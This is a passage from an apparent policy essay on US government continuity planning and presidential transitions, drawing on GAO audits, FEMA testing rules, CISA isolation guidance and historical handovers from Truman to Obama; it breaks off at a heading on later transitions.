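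Recovery is harder if the original staff never come back. The directive lists "hiring and training replacement personnel" as a reconstitution activity, but it doesn't explain how to train them or require the substitutes to overlap with the new team. If all 60 examiners were gone, the Denver group might be the only people left who could teach the job, and the agency would be unwise to send them back to their grants on the day the new office opened.

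## What audits, exercises and emergencies show about continuity plans

The claims office could complete its worksheet, sign its delegations and fill its Denver roster without knowing whether Denver can decide 800 claims a day. It would have to try it to find out, which is why federal rules require exercises, equipment tests and regular reports. Congressional auditors examined agencies' plans and exercises in three reports between 2004 and 2007, but learned much more about what agencies had written down than about who could do the work.

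### What agencies must test and report

How often an agency must exercise a function depends on the function's rank. FEMA also requires a yearly exercise of the leaders' ability to direct the agency in an emergency, and many smaller tests.

| Requirement | How often | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise of a primary mission essential function | Yearly | Whether the agency can keep performing the function under its plan |
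| Exercise of any other mission essential function | Every two years | The same |
| After-action report | After each exercise | What the agency found |
| Test of alert procedures for continuity staff | Quarterly | Whether staff receive the call |
| Test of main and backup communications | Quarterly | Whether the equipment works |
| Test of access to essential records from alternate sites | Yearly | Whether staff can open the files |
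| Continuity status report | Monthly | The agency's own account of its capacity, leaders, communications and sites |
| Self-assessment | Quarterly | The agency's own opinion of its plans and programme |
| FEMA assessment | Every two years | Whether the agency's records satisfy outside evaluators |

Only the exercises come close to measuring whether people can perform a function, but FEMA sets no minimum output for them. The claims office could probably satisfy the rule by deciding 20 practice claims in a morning, which would be little evidence that it could decide 800 a day for a month.

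The equipment tests measure actual performance, but more narrowly. FEMA wants them to produce quantifiable results under conditions that resemble everyday work. It also measures how quickly people respond to messages from its emergency notification system, which tests their performance, but only on that one task.

The monthly and quarterly reports depend on the agency's own judgement. They are still useful, because FEMA needs to know whether an agency's alternate site has lost power. But the claims office could report every month that it was able to decide claims, even if no one in Denver had decided one.

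Agencies may combine their own exercises with a national one that FEMA runs. If they do, they must help write the scenario and, if FEMA asks, supply evaluators. This is practical, because few outsiders could invent a realistic disaster claim, but it means the people who know the work help design the test.

### What auditors found in the plans

For GAO's *Continuity of Operations* (2004), auditors asked the 23 largest civilian departments and agencies for every headquarters continuity plan in place on 1 October 2002. Three agencies had none, almost three years after the deadline for having one. The auditors assessed 34 plans, including some from smaller organisations within the departments, against the 1999 FEMA circular then in force. They turned the circular into a series of questions and answered each "yes", "partially" or "no" for every plan.

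In a follow-up, GAO's *Continuity Of Operations* (2005), auditors asked similar questions about plans in place on 1 May 2004. Two analysts read each plan independently and then agreed on an answer, with a third to settle disputes. The table gives the full 2002 results for selected questions, and the number of plans that earned a "yes" when auditors returned to the same organisations.

| What the agency had documented | 2002: yes | 2002: partially | 2002: no | 2004: yes |
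|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would succeed the agency's head | 28 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| At least some essential functions | 25 | 4 | 5 | 31 |
| A goal of resuming within 12 hours and continuing for 30 days | 25 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| Two independent means of emergency communication | 25 | 2 | 7 | 33 |
| An alternate site | 24 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| A roster of people to perform the functions | 22 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| The order of priority among functions | 13 | 2 | 19 | 14 |
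| The staff and resources each function needs | 8 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| The systems and data each function needs | 7 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Dependence on other functions and organisations | 6 | 9 | 19 | 8 |
| When emergency powers begin and end | 5 | 20 | 9 | 7 |
| A yearly internal exercise | 3 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| Enough space and equipment at the alternate site | 2 | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Where and how staff can reach essential records | 2 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
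| Yearly training for continuity staff | 1 | 11 | 22 | 1 |
| Orientation for potential successors | 0 | 7 | 27 | 5 |

There were 34 plans in 2002 and 35 in 2004, because two organisations that had shared a plan had separate ones by 2004. The row on space covers only 33 of the 2002 plans, because one agency intended to hand its work to staff already at another site.

Agencies did best on things one official could settle quickly, such as a list of successors or a 12-hour goal. They did worst on what a newcomer would need most. In 2002, only two plans fully explained how staff could get to essential records, and none fully required orientation for people who might have to take over.

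The scores are an imperfect guide to readiness. An agency that prepared well but wrote little down would score badly. An agency could also earn a "yes" for naming its essential functions even if it had chosen the wrong ones.

Agencies that listed any essential functions in their 2002 continuity plans listed between 3 and 399. One department included "provide speeches and articles for the Secretary and Deputy Secretary" but left out nine of its ten programmes that the president's budget office had classed as having a high impact on the public. Across all the agencies, the plans omitted 20 of 38 such programmes, a group that included food stamps, air traffic control and Social Security benefits. Six agencies that made or collected payments did not mention the Treasury in their plans, although it handles payments for most of the government.

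These mistakes matter because the rest of a continuity plan is based on the list. An agency doesn't arrange staff, records or a site for a function it has left off, and it can't protect 399 functions equally well.

GAO gave three reasons for the errors. FEMA's circular defined essential functions in general terms, without criteria for choosing them. FEMA then assessed agencies' planning without reviewing the functions they had chosen. It also had not run an exercise across agencies that might have exposed the omissions, because after the attacks of September 2001 it cancelled the one planned for 2002. FEMA officials said they had lacked the legal and budgetary authority for closer oversight. GAO disagreed that FEMA lacked the authority, but FEMA was clearly short of staff, with about 13 people until 2003 to guide and oversee planning for the whole executive branch and write FEMA's own plan.

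By 2004 most scores had risen, but two of the 23 agencies still had no plan. The longest list of essential functions had grown to 538, and one agency's list included "champion decision-making decisions". Half of the 20 agency-level plans were unsigned.

The biggest improvement was in exercises. Among the organisations in both reviews, the number that had taken part in a joint exercise rose from one to 25. Almost all of this increase came from a single event that FEMA organised in May 2004. Agencies made less progress on the internal exercises they had to arrange themselves each year. More organisations could show that they had met part of that requirement, but the number that had met all of it fell from three to one.

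### What agencies claimed and what they could document

For the 2005 report, auditors also asked the 23 agencies whether they had followed eight sound practices in choosing and checking their essential functions. Many said they had, and the auditors then asked for supporting documents.

| Practice | Agencies that said yes | Agencies with adequate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Form a planning committee with representatives from across the agency | 20 | 8 |
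| Identify the resources each function needs | 16 | 2 |
| Identify what each function depends on | 14 | 0 |
| Draw up a schedule for the planning work | 16 | 5 |
| Identify and rank threats | 15 | 4 |
| Analyse the risks to each function and the impact of losing it | 11 | 2 |
| Have a strategy for checking the plan and its functions | 17 | 1 |
| Change the list of functions after checking it | 10 | 0 |

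Officials may have discussed the risks at length in a meeting even if no document records it. GAO found it hard to believe that a thorough risk analysis would go unrecorded, and this is certainly less likely for a complicated function than for a simple one. But an unrecorded discussion is little help to a newcomer, because only the people who attended know what they concluded.

FEMA had meanwhile been building a system to collect readiness data from agencies and had promised to verify the data, but it dropped that promise. Officials said verification was unnecessary because the May 2004 exercise had successfully tested agencies' plans and because of other improvements. They based their view of the exercise on reports from the agencies.

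The old scores are a poor guide to today's plans because guidance and requirements have since changed. FEMA issued fuller guidance on choosing essential functions in June 2004. In January 2005 the White House defined the eight national essential functions and asked major agencies to submit their own priority functions for review. The business process analysis now requires agencies to record most of what was missing in 2002. The old scores are better evidence of how agencies behave when nobody checks their answers, which is still relevant to the monthly and quarterly reports.

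### The exercise of June 2006

FEMA ran another government-wide exercise, Forward Challenge 06, from 19 to 22 June 2006. Agencies had to respond to a heightened alert over weapons of mass destruction by activating their plans, sending staff to alternate sites and performing essential functions. An official from another agency watched each participant and completed a checklist of its activities.

The auditors had also planned to observe the exercise, but two days beforehand the Department of Homeland Security told them they could not, despite an earlier agreement. The department then took until the following March to supply the documents they requested. GAO's *Continuity Of Operations* (2007) therefore relies on records and interviews from eight agencies with major responsibilities in national disasters.

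All eight said they had performed essential functions during the exercise, but only four could show which ones. The examples included keeping control of the organisation and giving information to the public. These are important jobs, but a headquarters does them, so they show little about whether an agency could have kept deciding claims or paying benefits.

The participants were staff the agencies had already chosen for continuity work. Five agencies could document that they had moved such staff to an alternate site. One moved 13% of its designated team and another moved 89%. If the 60 examiners in the claims office were its designated team, those shares would be eight people and 53. With eight examiners, the office could test the doors, computers and phones, but it would not learn how the full operation would run.

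So the exercise tested relocation by people who had prepared for it. None of the eight agencies appears to have given newcomers an unfamiliar function, and FEMA's instructions did not require them to.

One agency's test was more realistic than planned because its main power supply failed by accident and the backup ran for several hours. Only one other agency said it had tested backup power. All eight tested their communications and held a debriefing afterwards, where they identified their three main strengths and three main areas for improvement.

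The Department of Homeland Security argued that the external evaluators' reports contained more documentation than GAO had acknowledged. GAO replied that it had considered those reports, and that many did not specify which functions or capabilities the agency had tested. It added that good records would help new staff after a change of administration see what their agency had and hadn't tested. FEMA's current directive requires agencies to document their findings for the functions they test in exercises, which ought to prevent the worst gaps in the records.

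### When the disruption is real

A real emergency can reveal what an exercise misses, but only if somebody records who did the work. In its three reports, GAO cited several disruptions as reasons for agencies to plan, including the attacks of September 2001, Hurricane Isabel in 2003 and asbestos in the Interior Department's headquarters. It did not examine how the agencies had performed.

We would learn little about newcomers from many such disruptions anyway. Snow closed federal offices in Denver for three days in March 2003, but an office that can stop for five working days could have waited for the snow to clear. Telework during a pandemic can show that a function survives without its building, but not that newcomers could run it, because the people working from home already know the job.

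In February 2026, funding lapsed for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, the office that oversees continuity planning, because Congress had not reached an agreement. A few days earlier, a senior FEMA official had testified to Congress that a lapse would send many employees home and could weaken FEMA's readiness for major incidents (Phillips, 2026, *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts*). He said emergency response would continue because FEMA's disaster fund still had money and the department's plan for a lapse exempted lifesaving work.

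By 23 February, the lapse had lasted ten days. The next day, the Puerto Rican newspaper El Nuevo Día relayed a Washington Post report on an internal email to FEMA's acting head (*“Significativamente limitada” la capacidad de FEMA de responder a una emergencia nacional*, 2026). According to the email, the lapse had "significantly limited" FEMA's ability to keep the government running in an emergency. FEMA had suspended staff in its Office of National Continuity Programs and postponed training and exercises of alert systems. Too few people remained to do the essential work easily.

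The department disputed part of this account. Its spokeswoman said that it had stopped travel for training but still authorised trips needed for national security, and that the lapse would not affect operations for the State of the Union address.

Phillips was asking Congress to prevent a lapse, so he had a reason to stress the harm. The email is more persuasive because officials wrote it for their own chief, but it too describes a greater risk rather than an essential function that stopped. Newcomers did not take over from the suspended staff, whose colleagues carried on with fewer people.

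The episode illustrates how easily readiness is put aside for other work. An agency can postpone an exercise for a week without visible damage, so exercises are easy to cut when money or staff run short, but the damage grows with time. This lapse was still under way on 29 April, more than ten weeks after it began, when Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Starts Triaging Disaster Relief as Shutdown Drains Funds* (2026) reported that FEMA would pause everything except lifesaving operations.

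### Testing the whole system

The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been urging a more demanding kind of test. In May 2026 it launched CI Fortify, an initiative to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water utilities, keep essential services going when a cyberattack or international crisis cuts off the internet, phones or suppliers. The advice is not meant for government departments writing continuity plans, but they face a similar problem.

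CISA expects operators to be able to work in isolation for "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. CISA also advises them to document how their systems operate and to practise switching to manual work in case the systems fail. CI Fortify goes further than a plan to move staff to another building, because staff may have to do by hand what a machine normally does.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and international partners followed in July with detailed guidance on isolation. It advises operators to first identify the systems and networks that their essential service cannot run without. They should then identify the customers who depend most on that service, such as military sites, and set a target for how much power or water to supply. The guidance also advises them to record every connection between their vital systems and the outside world, decide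 in advance what will trigger each stage of disconnection, and keep a paper copy of the plan.

The guidance also recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of only some may miss a dependency. The claims office could easily make this mistake. If Denver's substitutes decided real claims for a week while headquarters' mailroom kept scanning the letters, the exercise would go well and nobody would notice that Denver had no way to open and scan the mail itself.

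The technology news site MeriTalk reported that Matthew Rogers, a CISA expert on industrial control systems, told an agency event on 21 September, "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work." He added that short, isolated tests could give operators false confidence. CISA was still preparing its guidance on recovery, so his remarks were not a formal standard.

A full test, which disconnects every vital system, interrupts normal work and could cause the outage the operator is preparing for. Rogers accepted that organisations could start small, for example by checking whether employees can reach one another by backup methods. That seems a reasonable way to begin, provided nobody reports a successful check as proof that the service would keep running in an outage.

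### Whether planning helps when nobody follows the plan

One could accept all these criticisms and still defend continuity plans on the grounds that the work of producing them matters more than the text. On this view, officials who have argued over priorities, met their suppliers and found the gaps will cope better in a crisis, even if nobody opens the plan. Matthew Springer, another CISA official, made a version of this argument at the September event. He said working through an organisation's dependencies would raise hard issues, but "better we think through those now than in time of crisis".

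Some results of planning remain useful after the planners leave. A backup server, a lease on a second building and a signed delegation of authority will all help a newcomer who has never opened the plan. If planning leads an agency to train a group in Denver, people there will be able to do at least some of the work.

But the audits of 2004 and 2005 give reason to doubt that agencies always did this preparation. An agency that makes payments would be unlikely to forget the Treasury if it had thought carefully about its dependencies. Only ten of the 23 agencies said they had changed their list of essential functions as a result of checking it, and none of them could document this.

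Preparation also fades. The 38 high-impact programmes came from a list the budget office drew up in March 1999, when agencies feared that their computers would fail at the start of 2000. According to GAO, agencies prepared those programmes thoroughly, identifying the partners involved, testing data exchanges with them and writing continuity plans that fitted together. Yet by October 2002, the agencies' general continuity plans omitted more than half of the programmes. Some agencies may have decided that a programme could wait in an emergency, but much of the earlier thinking seems never to have reached the later plans.

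The defence of planning is that planners learn things they don't need to look up afterwards. The more basic difficulty for newcomers is that this knowledge leaves with the planners. If the claims director spent six months learning how the office really works and wrote two sentences about it, the director's successor would have only those two sentences to work from.

To find out what its planners knew but had not written down, the claims office could give a few employees from another department the continuity plan, the manual and some old claims, and ask them to decide the claims while experienced examiners watched without helping. It could then compare their decisions with the original ones and the results of any appeals. The questions the newcomers wanted to ask would best show what the documents lacked.

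## What an agency must prepare for a new administration

An agency knows when its political leaders may have to leave, whereas it cannot know when a flood will close its offices. A new president takes office on 20 January, about 11 weeks after the election. Agencies start preparing months before the vote because the winner's representatives may arrive within days of the result.

### How the law developed

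In the *Presidential Transition Act of 1963*, the US Congress declared that disruption during a change of president could harm the country's safety and well-being. The act also authorised the government to pay for a president-elect's offices, staff and travel. Until then, the winner's party had covered most of the cost. Despite its title, the act became law in March 1964. For more than 40 years, it mainly provided help after the election.

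Congress has since moved much of the work earlier, according to Hogue's *Presidential Transition Act* (2024), written for the Congressional Research Service. A 2010 law offered candidates help before the election. A law that took effect in March 2016 created two councils to coordinate the outgoing administration's preparations and set the deadline for briefing materials. A March 2020 law added succession plans for political posts, and a December 2022 law addressed elections in which the winner is unclear.

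### Who does the preparing

At least six months before a presidential election, the head of each agency must choose a senior career employee to run its transition. Each major component needs one too. Political appointees may still oversee the work, but putting them in charge is awkward. They may not want to be seen planning for defeat while the president is seeking re-election, and they need to find new jobs if the president has lost.

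About half of the directors who served on the interagency council in 2016–17 came from their agency's central administration or management office, according to the Partnership for Public Service. People from that office know how the agency gets its budget and hires its staff, but they may never have decided a relief claim, so they depend on the claims office to tell them what matters there. The Partnership suggests sending every office the same form so that the answers are usable.

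The Agency Transition Directors Council brings the career leads together. One of its two chairs comes from OMB, the president's budget office, and the other from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government property. In 2024, OMB asked 20 large or central agencies to name directors for the council, while more than 100 smaller bodies only had to name a contact. The council advises agencies on their briefing materials and must ensure that agencies finish them on time. The General Services Administration (2024) told Congress that the council had met in May, June and July that year and planned to continue monthly. A separate White House council gives guidance and runs emergency exercises.

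Agencies must have a succession plan for every senior political post by 15 September. The plans must follow the rules on acting officials, including the Vacancies Act. The Partnership for Public Service recommends using the time between September and election day to train the career officials who will fill in, since some of them will be running an agency on the afternoon of 20 January.

### From election year to the first months in office

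| When | What should happen | Is it a legal requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | The agency's head names a career official to lead the transition | Yes |
| July to October | Staff write the briefing materials | The law sets no schedule for drafting |
| 1 September | GSA and each main candidate agree terms for offices and services | Yes, as far as practicable |
| 15 September | The agency has its succession plans in place | Yes |
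| 1 October | The outgoing administration and each main candidate agree terms for access to agencies | Yes, as far as practicable |
| 1 November | The briefing materials are ready | Yes |
| November to mid-December | Review teams visit agencies and report to the president-elect | Agencies must brief the teams, but the president-elect decides where to send them |
| 20 January | The president takes office and the first appointees start work | The Constitution sets the date |
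| February to August | The agency helps later appointees settle in and saves its transition papers for next time | No |

Most large and medium-sized agencies receive a review team by Thanksgiving, in late November, and can expect to answer its questions for only four or five weeks. Some smaller agencies never receive one.

The people an agency briefs in November may not be the ones who arrive in January. Some presidents also send in temporary "beachhead" teams, whose appointees can serve for up to 120 days before permanent leaders take over. The agency may therefore have to brief three groups of newcomers.

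### What must happen before a review team can enter

Before the election, agencies limit their contact with candidates' staff. *Guidance on Presidential Transition Preparations* (Miller and Whiteman, 2024) told agencies to refer all enquiries to the council's chairs and not to discuss official business with a candidate's team without written approval.

The law provides for two agreements with each main candidate. The September agreement covers practical help from GSA, such as offices and computers. The October agreement sets the conditions under which transition staff, including review teams, may have access to agencies' employees, buildings and documents. The law requires the government to conclude both agreements only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a candidate can delay signing.

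The October agreement must include an ethics plan that requires members of the transition team to sign a code of conduct, keep non-public information confidential and avoid particular matters in which they have a conflict of interest. A lawyer who represented a contractor in a dispute with the claims office, for example, should not review that dispute. The transition team must also publish each member's name, most recent employer and source of funding before it first contacts an agency.

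Under the 2020 agreement between the Trump White House and the Biden transition, which the Partnership reprints in its guide, the transition's chair had to send the White House a list of team members and confirm that they had met the disclosure and ethics requirements. The White House then passed the names to the agencies. Before sharing non-public information, an agency had to explain the confidentiality rules and have the member sign a statement about financial interests. It also had to keep a record of what it disclosed. Members could receive classified information only if they also had a security clearance and a need to know.

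None of this can start until there is a winner or a small set of possible winners. In 2020, agencies had to wait until 23 November for GSA to recognise Joe Biden as president-elect. Under the 2022 amendment, if two or more candidates have still not conceded five days after the election, each of them can receive transition support, and officials must try to give them equal access to agencies. An agency could therefore have to brief two rival teams. GSA can recognise a single winner before the official count if the result is "substantially certain".

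The agency's transition director must brief the team once it is ready and the agreement is in force, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Presidential Transition Act Post Election Requirements* (2020).

### What goes into the briefing book

The statute doesn't list what the briefing materials must contain, but it requires that a classified summary for the president-elect cover operational threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force.

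In their guidance, Miller and Whiteman asked agencies for at least an overview of the organisation, its most urgent operational matters, its budget, its leadership structure and its dealings with Congress. They left the format and any other contents to the agencies.

Many agencies start from the *Agency Briefing Book Sample Table of Contents* (2016), a template that the Partnership for Public Service developed with OMB for the 2016 election and the directors' council endorsed. It drew on interviews with former incoming leaders and agency transition leads, so it reflects what earlier readers wanted to know. The table below lists its main parts, with entries that the claims office's agency might write.

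| Part of the book | Question it answers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts and briefing schedule | Whom can we ask? | The director of claims will brief the team on Tuesday at 10 a.m. |
| Organisation | Who is responsible for what? | Sixty examiners decide relief claims and report to the director |
| Personnel | Who are the leaders, and which posts will we have to fill? | The director is a career official and will stay. The assistant secretary above her will leave on 20 January |
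| Urgent issues | What will go wrong first if we do nothing? | The contract for inspecting damaged homes ends on 15 February |
| Pending decisions | What do we have to decide, and by when? | Whether to extend the contract or seek new bids, by 31 January |
| Approval process | How does a decision become official? | The lawyers and the budget office review the contract before the assistant secretary signs it |
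| Quick wins | What can we achieve in 100 days? | A shorter application form, which needs no new law |
| Budget | How much money is there, and how much of it can we move? | At the present rate, relief money will run out in June |
| Oversight findings | What have auditors already criticised? | The inspector general found that one refusal in ten gave no reason |
| Congress | Who will question us, and about what? | A Senate committee plans a hearing on the backlog in March |
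| Administrative information | How do we get into the building and log on? | Passes, parking, computer access and an evacuation plan |

A review team could use these entries to warn the president-elect that somebody must be able to sign the inspection contract within 11 days of the inauguration, and that filling the assistant secretary's post is therefore more urgent than it looks.

But the agency can't tell the team everything about the contract. Because the readers are not federal employees, Miller and Whiteman advised agencies to include only information they could release to the public, and to leave out internal deliberations. The agency can write in the book that a decision is due on 31 January, but it generally can't include the director's private advice that the current inspectors are incompetent. The October agreement provides a way to clear such information for particular people.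 Otherwise, the agency has to keep it for the appointees.

The appointees' longer book, the "owner's manual", adds lines of succession, workforce trends, staff survey results, recent regulations, lawsuits and the concerns of unions and interest groups. It also includes emergency procedures and information on continuity of operations, so a new leader may first learn about the continuity plan from the briefing book. Some agencies produce a single set of materials for both audiences and let offices supply the detail later.

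Agencies try to keep briefing materials short because the readers have little time. For the 2016–17 transition, the Defense Department cut the template to one-page summaries and two-page papers on five to ten priority issues. The Environmental Protection Agency also limited its issue papers to two pages. Its form called for a summary, upcoming deadlines, background, the outside groups likely to complain, and possible ways forward.

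According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Tips for federal agencies when creating transition briefing materials* (2024), the materials should show a new team what it must know and do on its first day and over the next 30, 60 and 90 days. The Partnership also encourages agencies to explain why a fact matters. An organisation chart, for instance, can highlight the posts that a president should fill first.

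It is hard to tell whether the books pass that test, partly because the law doesn't require anyone to check. *Agency Preparation for Transitions Act of 2024* (2024), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on a bill to amend the act, pointed out that the law required no review of agencies' successes and difficulties after a transition. GAO had reviewed the 2016–17 transition without being required to. The bill would have made such a review compulsory and brought forward the deadline for briefing materials.

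### When the office itself is empty

The White House has a harder problem than the agencies because most of its senior staff leave with the president, and the outgoing president's records go to the National Archives. A new press secretary or staff secretary can therefore start with few files and few colleagues who have done the job.

The White House Transition Project, a non-partisan group of scholars, tries to make up for this with briefs on individual White House offices, based on interviews with people who held the posts. Each brief describes how several people did the same job under different presidents, whereas an agency's briefing book describes the agency as it stands in a particular November. A newcomer can learn from the office briefs which arrangements worked and where previous holders got into trouble.

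This makes the office briefs closer to desk manuals, but they cannot replace the files. Former officials can explain how they organised the flow of paper to the president, but they cannot say which papers are waiting today. They may also remember their own methods more favourably than their colleagues would. Asking several people who held the same job is a sensible check, because a habit that suited one president may have annoyed the next.

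### Leaders decide and the staff carry on

Agency briefing books can leave out most of this practical knowledge because their readers will make decisions and career staff will carry them out. The stated purpose of the 2020 access agreement was to help the president-elect and his associates make informed decisions as soon as they took office. The Partnership also considers briefing materials most valuable when they help new leaders make decisions early. In 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency told the Trump team whose approval it would need for everything from a new regulation to a page on the agency's website.

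The arrangement works well for the claims office. A new assistant secretary who wants to help homeless claimants first can learn from the briefing book who must approve the change and what it might cost. The same 60 examiners will decide the claims in the new order the next morning, so the assistant secretary doesn't need to know how they tell flood damage from neglect.

The Partnership suggests that agencies also tell new leaders about significant workforce changes, such as how many employees are eligible to retire. If the briefing book reported that 40 of the 60 examiners could leave within a year, the assistant secretary would have good reason to start hiring. If all 40 left, the new examiners would have to learn the job from the remaining 20 or from whatever the others had written down.

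## What incoming administrations did with their briefings

A candidate who defeats the party in power has usually spent a year telling voters that the government is doing a bad job, and may not want its advice. Some winners have refused their predecessor's briefings, and at least one inherited a plan he should have dropped. Participants have described well what outgoing officials handed over, but have said much less about who read it and what the readers then did.

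### Early offers and refusals

Harry Truman knew little about the government's work when Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president in 1945, and nobody had properly briefed him on the atomic bomb. He wanted his successor to start better prepared. In the spring of 1952, after announcing that he would not run again, he told his staff to prepare for whoever won. That summer he offered both candidates intelligence briefings, lunch with the cabinet and a report from his White House staff, according to *Before the Oath* (2015), a study of presidential transitions by the political scientist Kumar.

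Adlai Stevenson, the candidate of Truman's own party, accepted Truman's offer of briefings, but Dwight Eisenhower declined. Eisenhower wrote that he had to remain free to criticise the administration, and that the two men should communicate only in ways that the whole country knew about. Truman replied that Eisenhower had let "a bunch of screwballs" come between them. Eisenhower had not seen the briefings when he refused them, so we can't judge their quality from his refusal. Having commanded the Allied armies in Europe, he may also have felt that he needed them less than most candidates.

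Eight years later, Eisenhower handed over to John F. Kennedy. In March 1960 Eisenhower had approved a CIA plan to overthrow Cuba's communist government, and the day before the inauguration he urged Kennedy to do whatever was necessary to see it through. Kennedy went ahead in April 1961, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed. The Partnership for Public Service's *Presidential Transitions are a Perilous Moment for National Security* (2023) argues that the change of president played a major part in the failure. A new administration's adoption of a plan it inherited therefore doesn't show that the handover went well.

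Dick Cheney, Gerald Ford's chief of staff, recalled that in 1976 Ford wanted the handover to Jimmy Carter to go well and his staff organised to help, but the Carter team wasn't interested. He described the winners' attitude as "If you're so smart, how come we beat you?" Cheney was on the losing side, so he may not be the fairest witness. But *Meeting the Freight Train Head On* (Kumar, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the same thing happens in most new administrations, if not among the most senior staff then one level down. The paper draws on interviews with 69 people who had worked in White Houses from Nixon's to Clinton's.

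Another obstacle they describe is that people often receive their jobs too late to consult anyone. New chiefs of staff are an exception. Presidents tend to choose them soon after the election, so they regularly talk to their predecessors. James Baker, Ronald Reagan's first chief of staff, asked earlier ones how to organise the office and whom to hire. A better memo from Ford's staff could hardly have prevented the confusion at the first meeting of Carter's senior aides. Carter had begun without a chief of staff, and nobody knew who should open the meeting. The aides sat around the table for a few minutes until the White House counsel volunteered because he was the oldest.

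### The Bush memoranda of 2008–09

George W. Bush's handover to Barack Obama is unusually well documented, and both sides praised it. About a year before the election, Bush decided he wanted a good transition whoever won. His National Security Council (NSC) staff, who coordinate foreign and defence policy for the president, wrote 40 classified memoranda for their successors.

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, described the format two weeks before the inauguration (Ward 2009, The Washington Times). Each memo covered what the administration had found when it took office, the strategy it had followed, what it thought it had achieved and what work remained. A chronology and the source documents followed the memo. Southern Methodist University's online collection, *The Transition*, contains more than 700 documents from the set, and *Hand-Off* (Hadley, Feaver and colleagues 2023)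 includes 30 of the memos.

This was far more than the two-page issue papers that some agencies later wrote for the Trump team. A newcomer can learn from a short paper that a decision is due, and from a chronology why the last three attempts to make it failed. The memos still dealt with policy rather than daily operations, because their readers would be advising a president.

Baker, the New York Times's White House correspondent, summarised the memos' advice in *From George to Barack*. Some of that advice can be compared with what happened next.

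| Subject | What the Bush team passed on | What happened | Can we trace it to the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Iraq | An agreement with Iraq to withdraw all American troops by the end of 2011 | Obama essentially kept to that timetable | Hardly. The agreement already existed, and his team would have known about it anyway |
| Iraq after 2011 | A warning that Iraqi leaders would want some American trainers, logistical troops and probably special forces to stay | Obama tried to negotiate this, but the talks collapsed | Possibly, though the Iraqis could have told him themselves |
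| Ukraine | A warning that the United States must prevent Russian challenges to Ukraine's territory, particularly Crimea | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022 | No. The memo identified the danger correctly, but this doesn't tell us whether anyone acted on it |

Brett McGurk, who wrote the Iraq memo, went on to work for Obama, and later for Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Even if Obama's Iraq policy had followed the memo line by line, we could not tell how much his advisers had relied on the memo and how much on McGurk himself, who was by then their colleague.

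*Hand-Off* adds a postscript to each memo, also written by the Bush team. The postscripts reconsider the policies and forecasts but say less about who in the Obama administration opened the files. In places they are franker than the memos. The 2009 memo on Iraq said that the war had gone badly until Bush sent more troops, but did not revisit the false intelligence that had led to the invasion. In her postscript, Meghan O'Sullivan, who had worked on Iraq for Bush, briefly mentions the intelligence and lists several strategic errors between 2003 and 2006: the United States sent too few troops, tried to hand control to the Iraqis too quickly and failed to confront Iranian influence. The postscript on North Korea suggests that Bush might have aimed to contain the country's nuclear programme instead of eliminating it.

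These admissions would presumably have been useful to Obama's advisers in 2009, but they appeared 14 years later. People who have just run a policy know the most about it but also have the most reason to defend it. An agency can expect the same difficulty with any handover document it asks departing staff to write.

### Why that transition went well

The Obama team sent 517 people into the agencies, and they prepared before they went instead of simply waiting for the memos. A planning document available from the Partnership for Public Service (2008) called for a 20-page "roadmap" to each agency, based on public information. The writers had to judge which strategic issues mattered most and what the team still needed to learn, rather than write a summary. They also drew up a list of people to consult in Congress and elsewhere.

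Review teams that prepare like this can use a briefing book to check their own ideas, which is much easier than reading it without preparation. Some members had also worked at the agencies they were reviewing. John McCain, the other candidate in 2008, had planned to do much less. He did not intend to send large teams because he belonged to Bush's party and expected a "friendly takeover".

According to Kumar, outgoing White House officials left a written record and also met their successors one to one to talk frankly about what had worked and what hadn't. Hadley was trying to arrange joint briefings on sensitive subjects for the old and new NSC teams. Kumar considers both the papers and the conversations essential, and she is probably right. But because the newcomers received both, we can't credit the papers alone.

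The two teams' best-known joint work took place on inauguration day. About four days earlier, intelligence agencies had picked up signs of a possible attack on the ceremony by al-Shabaab, a militant group based in Somalia. On the morning of 20 January 2009, Bush's and Obama's security officials met in the White House Situation Room. Hillary Clinton, the incoming secretary of state, asked what Obama should do if a bomb went off at the back of the crowd during his speech. The officials thought he should stay and finish unless he was in immediate danger himself. His advisers then discussed this with him, and no attack took place.

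Kumar thinks this meeting alone justified the work both sides put into the transition. It is good evidence that the new officials knew the issues and could work with the old ones, but weaker evidence about documents, since their predecessors were at the same table. Also, nobody had to carry out the plan. Joshua Bolten, Bush's chief of staff, was proud of the cooperation but admitted that he didn't know how the government would have handled an attack at the moment of the handover, when his own assistants had already turned in their badges.

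*Ready to Govern* (2010), the Partnership for Public Service's review of the same transition, drew partly on interviews with both sides. It praised the preparation but still concluded that the country had been "simply lucky". It recommended that outgoing and incoming officials rehearse a crisis together, such as a natural disaster. An exercise would at least show, before a real crisis, whether the newcomers could use what they had heard.

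### Readers who had not arrived yet

Many of the people the 2008 briefings were intended for did not work in the government when agencies prepared them. The Partnership cites a Washington Post count of 516 senior posts that needed Senate confirmation. The Senate had confirmed appointees to 76 of them (about 15%) after Obama's first 100 days, 240 by early August 2009 and 305 by the end of December, which left about two in five posts without a confirmed appointee.

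In 2001, George W. Bush had a similar count to Obama's, with 29 of about 500 officials confirmed after 100 days, according to the White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024). In nine of the 14 departments, the secretary was the only confirmed official.

Delays this long leave briefing books out of date. Suppose the assistant secretary who oversees the claims office arrives in December, 13 months after the agency finished its book. By then the contract for inspecting damaged homes has expired, the relief money that was due to run out in June is gone, and somebody else has dealt with both. She could probably skip the book without harm. She needs an account of the past 13 months, which the law on transitions doesn't require anyone to write.

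### From Obama to Trump, and from Trump to Biden

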